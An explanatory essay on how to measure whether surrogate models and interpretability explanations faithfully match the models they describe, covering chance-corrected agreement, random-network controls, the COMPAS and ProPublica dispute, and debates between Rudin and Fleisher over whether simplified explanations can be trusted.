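The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.56, a gain of about 12% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score. The one for Gemma-3-12B gained about 25%. With the transcript, the gain was between 92% and 100%. Telling which of several conversations a description came from was much easier, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. The descriptions therefore capture what a conversation is about but lose most of what separates a true account from a close rival.

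An Activation Oracle did no better, with a gain of 19% on Gemma. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the oracle received only the request "Describe this text" and no question about the accounts. The single activation that each explainer received may also have lacked some of the detail, which no explainer could then have recovered.

Another test largely rules out that excuse. Denamganaï added hints to multiple-choice questions and reran the model without them to find out when the hint had caused the answer. The transcript isn't enough to determine this, so reading activations could reveal something new. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence from the activation, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. Language models that read those descriptions, or the Activation Oracle's text, recovered little of this information once they could no longer use knowledge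 of the correct answers.

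## Measuring how well a surrogate matches the original

A misleading description of a model can still get a high reconstruction score, and an uninformative one can get a high agreement score. Suppose a lender's model approves 90% of applicants. A surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 90% of the time without using any information about them. Common measures of fidelity don't reveal this. For example, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) scores a small surrogate tree by the share of its predictions that match the original's, without correcting for agreement expected by chance.

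### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to compare two people's judgements, makes this allowance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two models would agree if each kept its own approval rate but chose whom to approve at random. For the surrogate that approves everyone, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. That equals the observed agreement, so κ is 0.

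A surrogate that has learned something might refuse 60 of the 100 applicants the original refuses and 20 of the 900 it approves. The two models then agree on 940 of the 1,000 applicants. The surrogate approves 92% of applicants, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.836, and κ is 0.104/0.164, or 0.63. Plain agreement has risen only from 90% to 94%.

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Suppose the original refuses only 100 applicants in 10,000. If the surrogate makes errors at the same rates as before, it refuses 60 of those 100 and 220 others. Agreement is 97.4%, but κ is 0.31. The low value seems right for a surrogate, because most of its refusals are ones the original didn't make.

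Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes as more stable when one answer is rare. It sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two approval rates. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) recommends AC1 for such data because it stays close to the observed agreement. That closeness is a drawback here, because the surrogate that approves everyone gets an AC1 of 0.89, with p at 0.95 and chance agreement at 0.095. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that "chance" always depends on an assumed model of how answers would fall without real agreement, so AC1 and kappa measure different things.

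*Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) suggests F1 as another option for unbalanced decisions. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the better surrogate has an F1 of 0.67 on refusals, and the one that approves everyone has an F1 of 0. But the one that approves everyone has an F1 of 0.95 on approvals, so F1 helps only if the builder computes it for the rarer decision.

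### Baseline, inputs and size

Kappa is one case of a more general comparison. Burger calls it Target-Model Skill and defines it for squared gaps between probabilities, but the same form works for decisions:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement with the original) / (baseline's disagreement with the original)

A skill of 0 means the surrogate is no better than the baseline. The surrogate with 94% agreement disagrees with the original 6% of the time, so its skill is 1 − 0.06/0.164 = 0.63 over chance (this is kappa) and 1 − 0.06/0.10 = 0.40 over approving everyone. If a one-line income rule already agreed with the original 93% of the time, the surrogate's skill over that rule would be only 0.14.

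Scores for numerical outputs need a baseline too. Munoz and colleagues use 1 minus the average relative gap between the surrogate's outputs and the original's. If the original predicts prices of 190,000, 200,000 and 210,000 for three houses, a surrogate that always predicts 200,000 scores 0.97. Its R² is 0, because R² uses the original's average output, here 200,000, as the baseline.

A surrogate's skill also depends on which inputs it is tested on. Burger's local surrogates for the two crescents of points had an average skill of 0.74 across the whole neighbourhood but 0.26 close to the cases they were meant to explain. Near those cases, their error was only about a quarter lower than that of the baseline, a constant prediction.

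Generated inputs can be impossible. Burger added random noise to five numerical features of census records, and about 73% of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, usually with a negative capital gain or loss. If a record has zero for both, symmetric noise makes at least one of them negative three times out of four. Preserving correlations between features didn't help, but resampling similar real records avoided the problem completely. LIME's own sampler, tested on different features, produced few impossible records, but a detector flagged 36% of its records as unusual, compared with 10% of real ones. A fidelity score based on such records partly measures how well the surrogate matches the original model on unrealistic inputs.

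A fidelity score should also be reported with the surrogate's size, since longer surrogates usually match the original better. For instance, *NN2Rules* (2022) converts a neural network into rules with 100% fidelity by design, but only the full list of rules achieves this.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict death or dependency after a stroke and let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra query them. The language model wrote surrogates with an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's surrogate, leaving about two-fifths less of the variation unexplained. But its surrogates typically had 128 terms, while the analyst's had 42. Liu and Yang didn't compare surrogates of equal length, so it's unclear whether the language model's surrogates matched the originals more closely because they were better or only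 because they were longer. They acknowledge that a clinician couldn't read the language model's surrogates at a glance.

An overall score can also hide poor fidelity for a small group, since the group has little weight in the average. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found significant gaps in fidelity between groups of people, for both local and global surrogates. Oversampling the rarer outcome left gaps of similar size, so unbalanced outcomes alone don't explain them. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) measures each rule's fidelity only on the cases it covers, which makes weak rules easier to find.

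### A faithful surrogate can predict badly

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tests whether a surrogate that matches a network also captures what makes the network accurate. The linearity score of a network f is

λ(f) = 1 − E[ ( f(x) − g(x) )² ] / Var( f(x) )

where g is the linear model closest to f. In other words, λ is the R² of the best linear surrogate, and the true outcomes play no part in it. Eshbaugh then compared how well three models predict the true outcomes: the network, its linear surrogate and an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data.

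| Dataset | λ(f) | R² on outcomes, linear model | R² on outcomes, network | R² on outcomes, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve, x·sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The artificial curve is a check on the score. It is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and explains none of the curve's variation.

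On insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network closely but predicted costs worse than the ordinary linear model did. The paper's abstract mentions several cases like this, but its results contain only one. The R² gap of 0.11 is surprisingly large. If both linear models are fitted by least squares to the same people and scored on those people, the surrogate can do worse only if the network's errors follow a linear pattern. A gap of 0.11 would then mean that a linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe for medical costs. Part of the gap may therefore come from chance or from differences in fitting and scoring.

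A third experiment, on California house prices, supports the general point, though it has no ordinary linear model for comparison. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of the income range. Although the fidelity score λ was about 0.65 for both middle and high incomes, the surrogate's typical error was larger than the network's for middle incomes (0.72 versus 0.52) and smaller for high incomes (0.84 versus 0.93). For low incomes, λ fell to 0.29, which again shows how much the score depends on the inputs.

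Despite these results, the surrogates may describe the networks accurately. With a λ of 0.92, the insurance surrogate summarizes the network's predictions well, even if it predicts medical costs poorly. But it can't explain why the network beats a linear model, because that advantage has to come from something nonlinear, which a linear surrogate leaves out.

A surrogate that closely matches a model can also reproduce the model's mistakes. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships that eight of the stroke models had learned and that were not already established in medicine. Liu and Yang tested these relationships on patients who joined the trial later. Of the relationships, 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Much of what the models had learned beyond the established risk factors was probably noise.

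### Comparing attributions

Attribution fidelity must be tested separately. The literature often calls it "internal fidelity", although measuring it may require only queries. An online guide from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes the typical procedure. The builder applies one attribution method, such as SHAP, to both models on the same inputs and counts how many of the top features they share.

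This count also needs a correction for chance. With 12 features, two random top-five lists share 5/12 of their entries on average, or 42%. An overlap of three out of five is 60%, but the correction used in kappa reduces it to 0.31.

The result also depends on the attribution method. Suppose the original adds one point of risk if an applicant is self-employed and has missed payments, but nothing if only one of these is true. The surrogate adds half a point for each. Both models add one point for an applicant with the two features.

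| Attribution method | Original: self-employed | Original: missed payments | Surrogate: self-employed | Surrogate: missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two models have identical Shapley values for this applicant because Shapley values average over cases in which the other feature is absent. Removing one feature at a time shows that clearing her missed payments would help her twice as much under the original model as under the surrogate. Counting shared top features would not reveal this difference with either method.

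An attribution method can also give different results when run twice on the same model, since a new sample sometimes changes the top feature. A builder should therefore first run the method twice on the original, because the surrogate's attributions can't be expected to match the original's more closely than those two runs match each other.

DFKI's guide also mentions comparing counterfactuals, which are changes to the input that would flip a decision. If a refused applicant needs 2,000 more in income to be approved by the original model but 10,000 more to be approved by the surrogate, advice based on the surrogate would mislead her, even if income is the most important feature in both models.

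*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) says internal fidelity is particularly hard to assess and that methods designed for rules extracted from tree ensembles are lacking. But prediction fidelity is not a substitute for it. Chlenski and colleagues compared their four measures for language models and advise researchers to validate a surrogate at the level they plan to interpret.

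### Several explanations with the same score

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends this advice to explanations of every kind. It scores an explanation by how well it answers chosen questions about a network, including some about interventions. But even once the questions are chosen, several incompatible explanations may get the best possible score.

In the paper's simplest example, a network copies its input into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. Suppose an input of 1 means the applicant has missed payments, and an output of 1 means refusal. A surrogate that uses only A matches every decision, and so does one that uses only B. We can't tell which is right by choosing the simpler one, because they are equally simple.

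An intervention can tell these surrogates apart. If a researcher forces A to 1 for an applicant with no missed payments, the network refuses her, but the surrogate that uses only B still approves her. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the surrogate that uses only A. Only a surrogate that uses both neurons matches the network every time. Adding more interventions to the test can shrink the set of surrogates that match perfectly but never enlarge it.

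Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit equally well in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

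Another test used interchange interventions, which swap internal values between runs, to check two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, in 159 placements altogether. Interventions therefore reduce the number of explanations but may not leave only one.

These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation. The median number of interpretations grew from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. The number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, so larger networks with many tasks could have fewer interpretations for their size, though nobody can check this exhaustively in a language model.

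### Controls with random networks and planted flaws

The dead salmon in the paper's title comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar check for neural networks: run the same method on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If B random networks provide the comparison, the p-value is

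p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If two of 100 random networks match the trained network's score, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches it.

The paper reports three experiments with linear probes, each using 100 random networks. In the first, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive from the activations of BERT, an early language model. They beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but their results did not differ significantly from those of probes on random networks at any layer. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, and only those on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than probes on random networks.

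The third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The random networks kept the trained model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before processing. These embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better.

The controls undermine the claim that training taught BERT to compute sentiment at those layers. The activations may still contain information about sentiment, because random layers can preserve the words of a review, and a probe can learn that "terrible" indicates a negative review.

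A linear surrogate may closely match a network with random weights. If it matches random networks as closely as the trained one, its high fidelity is real but is no evidence that training produced a simple rule. Outsiders who can't randomise the original's weights can shuffle its recorded outputs among the inputs and fit the surrogate again. Any pattern that still looks convincing comes from the method.

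Planted flaws test the opposite, whether a method finds something that is there. Liu and Yang made 24 copies of their stroke models and added one flaw to the output of each, such as lowering the risk for a particular group of patients. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a script written for the purpose found all 24. However, most of the flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for.

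The unmodified models served as a control. GPT-6 Astra reported an average of 17.3 problems per run on them, compared with 10.0 on the flawed copies. A program checked 1,089 of its reports from across all the models, and 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, while 15% of the checked reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model.

### A short protocol

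1. **Held-out inputs.** Test the surrogate on inputs that played no part in fitting it. Use real cases for claims about real people, and report results on generated cases separately.
2. **A baseline.** Choose it before seeing the results. It could be the original's average output, its most common decision or a simpler surrogate. Give the size of the surrogate next to its score.
3. **Chance correction.** For decisions, report kappa along with the number of matches and mismatches of each kind. Readers can then compute any other measure they prefer.
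4. **Results by subgroup.** Repeat the test for each group that matters, with a margin of error. At 90% agreement, the margin is about 8 percentage points for a group of 50 people and 2 points for a group of 1,000.
5. **Interventions.** Change one feature at a time for the same applicant in both models and compare how far the outputs move. For claims about internal steps, swap internal values as well.

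## Surrogates that give the same answers for different reasons

Suppose a lender's model refuses every applicant who missed a payment in the past year, approves everyone else and uses no other input. Most people who miss a payment also pay a late fee, and few others do, so the records of missed payments and late fees match for 95% of applicants. A surrogate that refuses only applicants who paid a late fee would give these results for 1,000 applicants.

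| Missed payment | Late fee | Applicants | Original | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 175 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 25 | Refuse | Approve |
| No | Yes | 25 | Approve | Refuse |
| No | No | 775 | Approve | Approve |

The surrogate's fidelity is 95%, and its agreement with the black box is still high after correcting for chance (κ = 0.84). But it is wrong about all 50 people whose two records differ, and it gives the wrong reason even for the 175 refusals it predicts correctly. A refused applicant who persuaded her bank to cancel the late fee would gain nothing.

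Changing one input at a time reveals the mistake. The builder submits the same application with and without the late fee, keeping the payment record the same. The original gives the same decision both times, while the surrogate's decision flips. A builder who has only stored outputs must rely on the 50 applicants whose records differ. If the file contains no such applicants, the builder can't tell from it which of the two inputs the original uses.

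If the data include both inputs, a fitting procedure would normally use missed payments, because they match the original's decisions perfectly. It would use late fees instead if the payment record were missing or unreliable. For example, if the builder's copy of that record had errors for 10% of applicants, late fees would match the original's decisions better.

Fidelity also depends on which test inputs the builder chooses. If the builder shuffles the late fees among the applicants before querying the original, the two records are no longer correlated. The surrogate's fidelity then falls to 68%, the level expected by chance, and κ falls to 0. Breaking the links between features can therefore reveal a wrong reason that realistic inputs would not, but it may also create applicants who couldn't exist.

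Language models can likewise give the same answers while relying on different sentences, and tests of internal fidelity are used to detect such differences. In the best-known dispute over a surrogate's reasons, however, outsiders couldn't query the original black box.

### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

The dispute concerns COMPAS, the secret score that US courts use to predict new arrests. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published alongside a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, describes its use in Broward County, Florida. Most people who enter jail there answer a questionnaire, and the software produces separate scores for the risk of any new crime and the risk of a violent one. Scores of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

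The scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. ProPublica reported that none of them is about race, but that one is about whether a parent ever went to jail or prison. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS and trades as equivant, says the number 137 is misleading. It explains in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the questions assess defendants' needs.

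The company's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the violence score, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce:

violence score = −w₁ · age − w₂ · age at first arrest + w₃ · history of violence + w₄ · vocation and education + w₅ · history of noncompliance

The last three inputs are subscales, which combine up to 26 questionnaire items. The weights are secret. The result is a raw score that can take any value, and the software converts it to the scale from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the local population.

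ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, a weighted sum on the log-odds scale, to predict whether COMPAS had rated each of 6,172 defendants medium or high risk instead of low. The inputs were sex, age, race, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the defendant was arrested again within two years. Being black had a weight of 0.477, and ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal.

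The 45% difference applies to a particular kind of defendant. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge and has no prior offences or later arrest, the regression gives a 17.9% chance of a higher score. For a black man with the same record, it adds 0.477 to the log-odds, which raises the chance to 25.9%, or 45% more. With five prior offences, the chances are 45% for a white man and 57% for a black man, a relative difference of only 26%.

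Rudin objects that a surrogate may use different inputs from the model it explains. COMPAS might use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that included race could still predict the scores well. Rudin therefore argues that ProPublica had no grounds for concluding that its surrogate used the same important features as COMPAS.

This is the late-fee problem again, and the objection is right about the formula's inputs. But ProPublica itself reported that the questionnaire doesn't ask about race. ProPublica's regression also includes arrests made after COMPAS produced the score, so it can't be a reconstruction of the formula. It is better read as a test of whether black and white defendants who are alike in certain ways get different scores, which can happen even if the formula never uses race.

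ProPublica's most famous finding comes from comparing COMPAS scores directly with later arrests, so it doesn't depend on a surrogate. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants medium or high risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk.

Whether unequal error rates show bias is a separate question. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) instead tested whether white and black defendants with the same rating were rearrested at similar rates, and found that they roughly were. About 73% of white and 75% of black defendants with a high rating had a new arrest, as did 29% and 35% of those with a low rating. Rudin and colleagues add that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's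 measure. Unequal error rates can therefore arise even when race is not an input.

### Reconstructing the score without race

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover part of the formula from the public data. According to the guide, only the two age terms can lower a score. Someone with no criminal history, whose first arrest is the current one and who gives the least risky answers, should therefore have the lowest possible score for that age. If the formula were linear in age, a plot of raw scores against age would have a straight lower edge.

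The lower edge was curved. For the general score, it fell by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that. For the violence score, it fell about eight times as fast before age 22 as after 48.

ProPublica's published results use three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45), not the straight-line effect of age that Rudin and colleagues say its regression wrongly assumed. The bands can still cause the same kind of error. On the reconstructed curve, the general score drops by 0.82 points between ages 25 and 45, but the regression has the same age term for everyone in that range. If the black defendants in this band are younger on average, some of the effect of age will show up as an effect of race.

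Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the general score and tried to predict the remainder with four methods, with and without race as an input. Race barely helped. The typical error of a linear model fell from 0.572 to 0.562, and that of boosted decision trees, the most accurate method, from 0.520 to 0.506. For every surrogate that used race, there was an almost equally accurate one that didn't. Someone choosing among equally faithful surrogates can choose a misleading one, as Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) show in *How do I fool you?*

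A small gain in fidelity doesn't mean that the effect of race is small, though. Adding race cut the linear model's mean squared error by 0.572² − 0.562², or about 0.011. Suppose this came entirely from a constant gap g between two groups that make up 60% and 40% of defendants, roughly the proportions of black and white defendants in ProPublica's data. Then

g² × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.011

and g is about 0.2 points. That is as much as the reconstructed curve gives for being four years younger, for a defendant under 33. This estimate is rough, and the gap could come from missing questionnaire answers instead of race, but it is too large to ignore.

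The reconstruction assumes that the data include people with the least risky answers at most ages. Rudin and colleagues couldn't check this for the parts of the questionnaire they lacked, and only the designers of COMPAS could confirm the result.

*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes the company's reply that the guide's formula is an informal description that leaves out transformations of the variables. This is consistent with a curved age term but doesn't confirm one. The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reconstruction had counted charges.

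When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, the relationship between the general score and criminal history became somewhat clearer. They may therefore have concluded earlier that the relationship was weak partly because they had used a stand-in for the real input, which is the problem with correlated inputs that they were warning about.

### Comparing the scores with the outcomes

Tan and colleagues had audited COMPAS with Distill-and-Compare before this reconstruction appeared. As with Lending Club, they fitted one model to the scores and another to the outcomes. Both models were additive, with a separate curve for each input, so a reader can subtract one age curve from the other. If the curve for the scores is higher at age 30, the score assigns 30-year-olds more risk than the outcomes justify. They added margins of error to separate such differences from noise, and rescaled the scores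 where necessary to make them comparable with the outcomes.

Tan and colleagues recovered the weights of the stop-and-frisk rule, and they also checked the method on a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The police released 16 inputs and said the score used eight of them. Given all 16, the surrogate assigned importance to the eight used inputs and none to the rest, which included race and sex. The outcome model did assign importance to the unused inputs, so the surrogate didn't ignore them just because they were uninformative.

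These checks show that the method can separate used from unused inputs when the data contain every input the original model uses, but not what happens when one is missing. A harder check would be to delete one of Chicago's eight used inputs and see whether race or sex took its place.

On COMPAS, the two models gave prior offences about the same effect, but they differed on other inputs:

- **Race.** The scores assigned black defendants more risk, and white defendants less, than the outcomes did. Tan and colleagues note that the outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination.
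- **Sex.** The scores assigned women more risk than the outcomes justified, and men less.
- **Age.** The models agreed between 20 and 70. The surrogate treated 18- and 19-year-olds as low risk, while the outcomes suggested that they had the highest risk. Only 3% of the sample was aged 18 to 20.

The result for the youngest defendants contradicts the later reconstruction of the same COMPAS scores, in which the age term is highest for the young. Rudin and colleagues think Tan and colleagues probably chose the right form of model, but that it used age to make up for missing questionnaire answers. For instance, if 18-year-olds tend to report less drug use and the data lack those answers, the surrogate will lower its age curve at 18.

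ProPublica's regression also found that women were about 19% more likely than comparable men to get a higher general score. But Rudin and colleagues report that, according to the documentation, both scores are calculated from age and the subscales, with no separate term for sex. If the documentation is correct, the regression's weight on sex must reflect some other factor, and its weight on race might too.

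Tan and colleagues also devised a test for missing inputs, which measures the correlation between the two models' errors. If COMPAS uses answers about drug use, for example, and drug use also predicts new arrests, then two models without those answers will tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for Lending Club, the Chicago score and the stop-and-frisk rule. The test can't identify what is missing, and it can't detect a missing input that affects the scores but doesn't predict outcomes.

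Other evidence points to missing inputs. None of the surrogates had a typical error below about 2 points on the 10-point scale, which would mean an R² of only about 0.5 if the scores were evenly distributed from 1 to 10. Neither a more flexible surrogate nor more data solved the problem, since random forests did no better than additive models and adding 3,000 people lowered the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. The inventory by Rudin and colleagues suggests which inputs were missing. They had all four items on criminal involvement but none of the 22 on education, work and substance abuse.

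### What the public data leave undecided about race

Missing questions can produce a weight on race even if the formula doesn't use race. Suppose a score adds 2 points for defendants who say they find it hard to get a job, and that 50% of black defendants and 30% of white defendants say so. A surrogate fitted without that question will give black defendants an extra

2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.4 points

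A score that ignored jobs and added 0.4 points for black defendants would produce the same weight. A reader can't tell from the weight alone which score produced it, but changing a defendant's answer about work would change only the score that uses jobs.

If the builder obtained the missing answers, the surrogate's weight on race would fall to zero for the score that uses jobs, because the job question accounts for the whole difference. Black defendants would still score 0.4 points higher on average. A flat curve for race therefore doesn't rule out indirect bias, although Tan and colleagues, who deliberately include race in their surrogates, suggest that it can indicate there is none.

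The weight on race therefore depends on which other inputs the surrogate has. An auditor needs all of the formula's inputs to learn what the formula uses, but can learn whether two groups get different scores by comparing the scores directly, without a surrogate.

For COMPAS, it is still unclear how far the unpublished answers about work, education and drugs act as stand-ins for race, and whether they predict new arrests well enough to justify their influence. Someone with access to the software could begin by changing those answers for one defendant at a time. The company says every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring. Defendants do not have that access. In Wisconsin, the report a court receives before sentencing must include a warning that the company keeps secret how it weights the factors.

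### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues more generally that a separate explanation must be wrong about the original model in some cases. If it had perfect fidelity, it would equal the original, and people could use the explanation instead.

This argument is nearly right for global surrogates. Researchers can extract trees with perfect fidelity from some random forests, but these trees support the rest of the argument, because an owner with a readable tree that always makes the same decision has little use for the forest. Nobody has a readable model that could replace a frontier language model, so a readable surrogate for an entire frontier model has to disagree with it on some inputs.

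The argument is weaker for explanations with a limited scope, because they can be incomplete without being false. For example, a lender's model might refuse everyone with four or more missed payments and use hundreds of inputs to judge everyone else. The explanation "The model refuses anyone with four or more missed payments" would be true without exception, but it couldn't replace the model because it doesn't cover the other applicants.

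Even a surrogate with 100% fidelity can give the wrong reason, as the late-fee surrogate would if late fees and missed payments matched for every applicant. Rudin's more serious complaint is that surrogates can use different features from the original. She suggests replacing the word "explanations" with terms such as "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Those terms would suit ProPublica's regression, which summarises how scores vary with race among otherwise similar defendants and doesn't need to describe the formula behind the scores.

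Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends surrogates against what he calls the rationalization objection. He sets it out as an argument with three premises:

1. The surrogate computes a different function from the original.
2. It sometimes gives different answers.
3. A model with both of these faults probably doesn't provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because many successful scientific models have both faults. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another. No real gas is like that, and the more complicated van der Waals equation is more accurate. But a student who learns the simple law still understands something about how gases behave.

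His other example concerns vampire bats, which share blood with bats that failed to feed. Biologists explain this with a game in which two players meet repeatedly and do better in the long run by returning favours. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they remove complications that would obscure how sharing could spread.

Philosophers call deliberate falsehoods of this kind idealizations. Fleisher argues that LIME's local surrogates have the same benefits. A weighted sum is simple enough to follow, a weight of zero marks a feature as unimportant, and restricting the surrogate to small changes focuses attention on changes an applicant could realistically make. He grants that a bad model can also be simple, so surrogates need the same kinds of support as scientific models, such as accurate predictions. He claims only that surrogates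 can provide understanding in principle, and accepts that current methods may often lack this support, since LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features matter most.

Fleisher's account of explanation helps separate useful simplifications from mistakes. He takes an explanation to be information about causal patterns, where changing one thing while holding others fixed changes another. The late-fee surrogate fails by this standard, because changing the fee has no effect on the original. Suppose the lender's model also gives a little weight to how long applicants have lived at their address. A surrogate that uses only missed payments is much more like the ideal gas law, because it correctly identifies missed payments as a cause, even though it leaves out another real cause and gets some borderline cases wrong.

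Correlated inputs also make zero weights harder to interpret. The late-fee surrogate gives missed payments a weight of zero, although the original model uses nothing else. A zero is better evidence that a feature is unimportant if the builder varied the features separately, as LIME does when it deletes random words. If the builder fitted the surrogate to past decisions, a zero may mean only that a correlated feature received the weight instead.

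The comparison with science therefore works best for a builder who can query the model. Physicists can heat a gas at constant volume, and they know roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down. A builder can likewise change the inputs to a loan model and map where the surrogate stops matching it. LIME's explanation of the wolf classifier was useful in this way because people only needed to know that the classifier relied on snow. Someone who has only a file of COMPAS scores can't run such experiments, so Rudin's warning applies fully.

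It also applies when a person contests a decision. Fleisher himself says that people who lose a loan, a job or their freedom have a right to the true reasons for it. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low when the decision rested on something else, it fails to respect that right, however well the explanation works for other applicants. Before relying on a surrogate's reason, the bank should at least raise only the income in her application and check whether the original model's decision changes.

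## Inputs on which the surrogate and the original disagree

Running a surrogate and the original on the same case shows whether their answers differ, but it is harder to detect when the surrogate gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The two models may disagree for four main reasons: the surrogate is too simple, its builder fitted it to inputs unlike real cases, new kinds of input arrived later, or the owner updated the original.

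### Surrogates that are too simple or fitted to the wrong inputs

Suppose a lender's model refuses the 10% of applicants who ask for the largest loans and the 10% who ask for the smallest, and approves everyone else. A surrogate that gives loan size a single weight and applies a cut-off can refuse people at only one end, so it can agree with the original on at most 90% of applicants, however many times the builder queries the original. A tree with two questions would match the original perfectly. The usual sign that a surrogate is too simple is that it does about as badly on the cases used to fit it as on new ones.

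The choice of inputs used to fit the surrogate can increase its disagreement with the original. Suppose 2% of real applicants ask for the smallest loans and 10% ask for the largest, but the builder generates applications with evenly spread loan sizes, so that 20% fall into the smallest category and 10% into the largest. The surrogate then best matches the original on the generated applications by refusing the smallest loans, but it is wrong about the 10% of real applicants who ask for the largest. A surrogate fitted to real applications would be wrong about only 2% of them.

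Generated inputs are most likely to be unrealistic when features are closely linked. Burger added random noise to pairs of features in a breast-cancer dataset, then applied a test that flags about 10% of real records as unusual. For mean radius and mean perimeter, which have a correlation of about 0.998, the test flagged 66% of the altered records, but only 12% when the noise preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which have a correlation of 0.31, it flagged about 7% with either kind of noise.

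Poor samples can also lead a surrogate to output values below 0 or above 1 when the original model outputs probabilities. Burger tested LIME's surrogates for census records on real people similar to the case being explained. With LIME's own samples, 18% of the surrogates' outputs were outside the range 0 to 1, compared with 3.6% when the samples were drawn from real records.

### New kinds of input

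A surrogate can match the original on every kind of input the builder tried and still fail on a new kind. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues studied this in small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They simplified part of each trained network instead of training a separate surrogate, but researchers likewise interpret such simplified versions in place of the original.

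The networks learned to close brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. After "( [ ]", for instance, the next closing bracket has to be ")". To predict it, a network must find the most recent bracket that is still open. An attention head does this by comparing lists of numbers, and Friedman and colleagues simplified the network by compressing those lists to as few as four dimensions. If the pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still got almost everything right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified network would wrongly conclude that the original had not learned a general rule.

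Another simplification, which let the attention head look only at the highest-scoring bracket, was misleading in the opposite direction. It matched the original well except on sequences nested more deeply than in training, where the original got about 75% right and the simplification did slightly better. A reader relying on it would therefore overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting. More varied samples couldn't have prevented this, because the simplification doesn't depend on any data.

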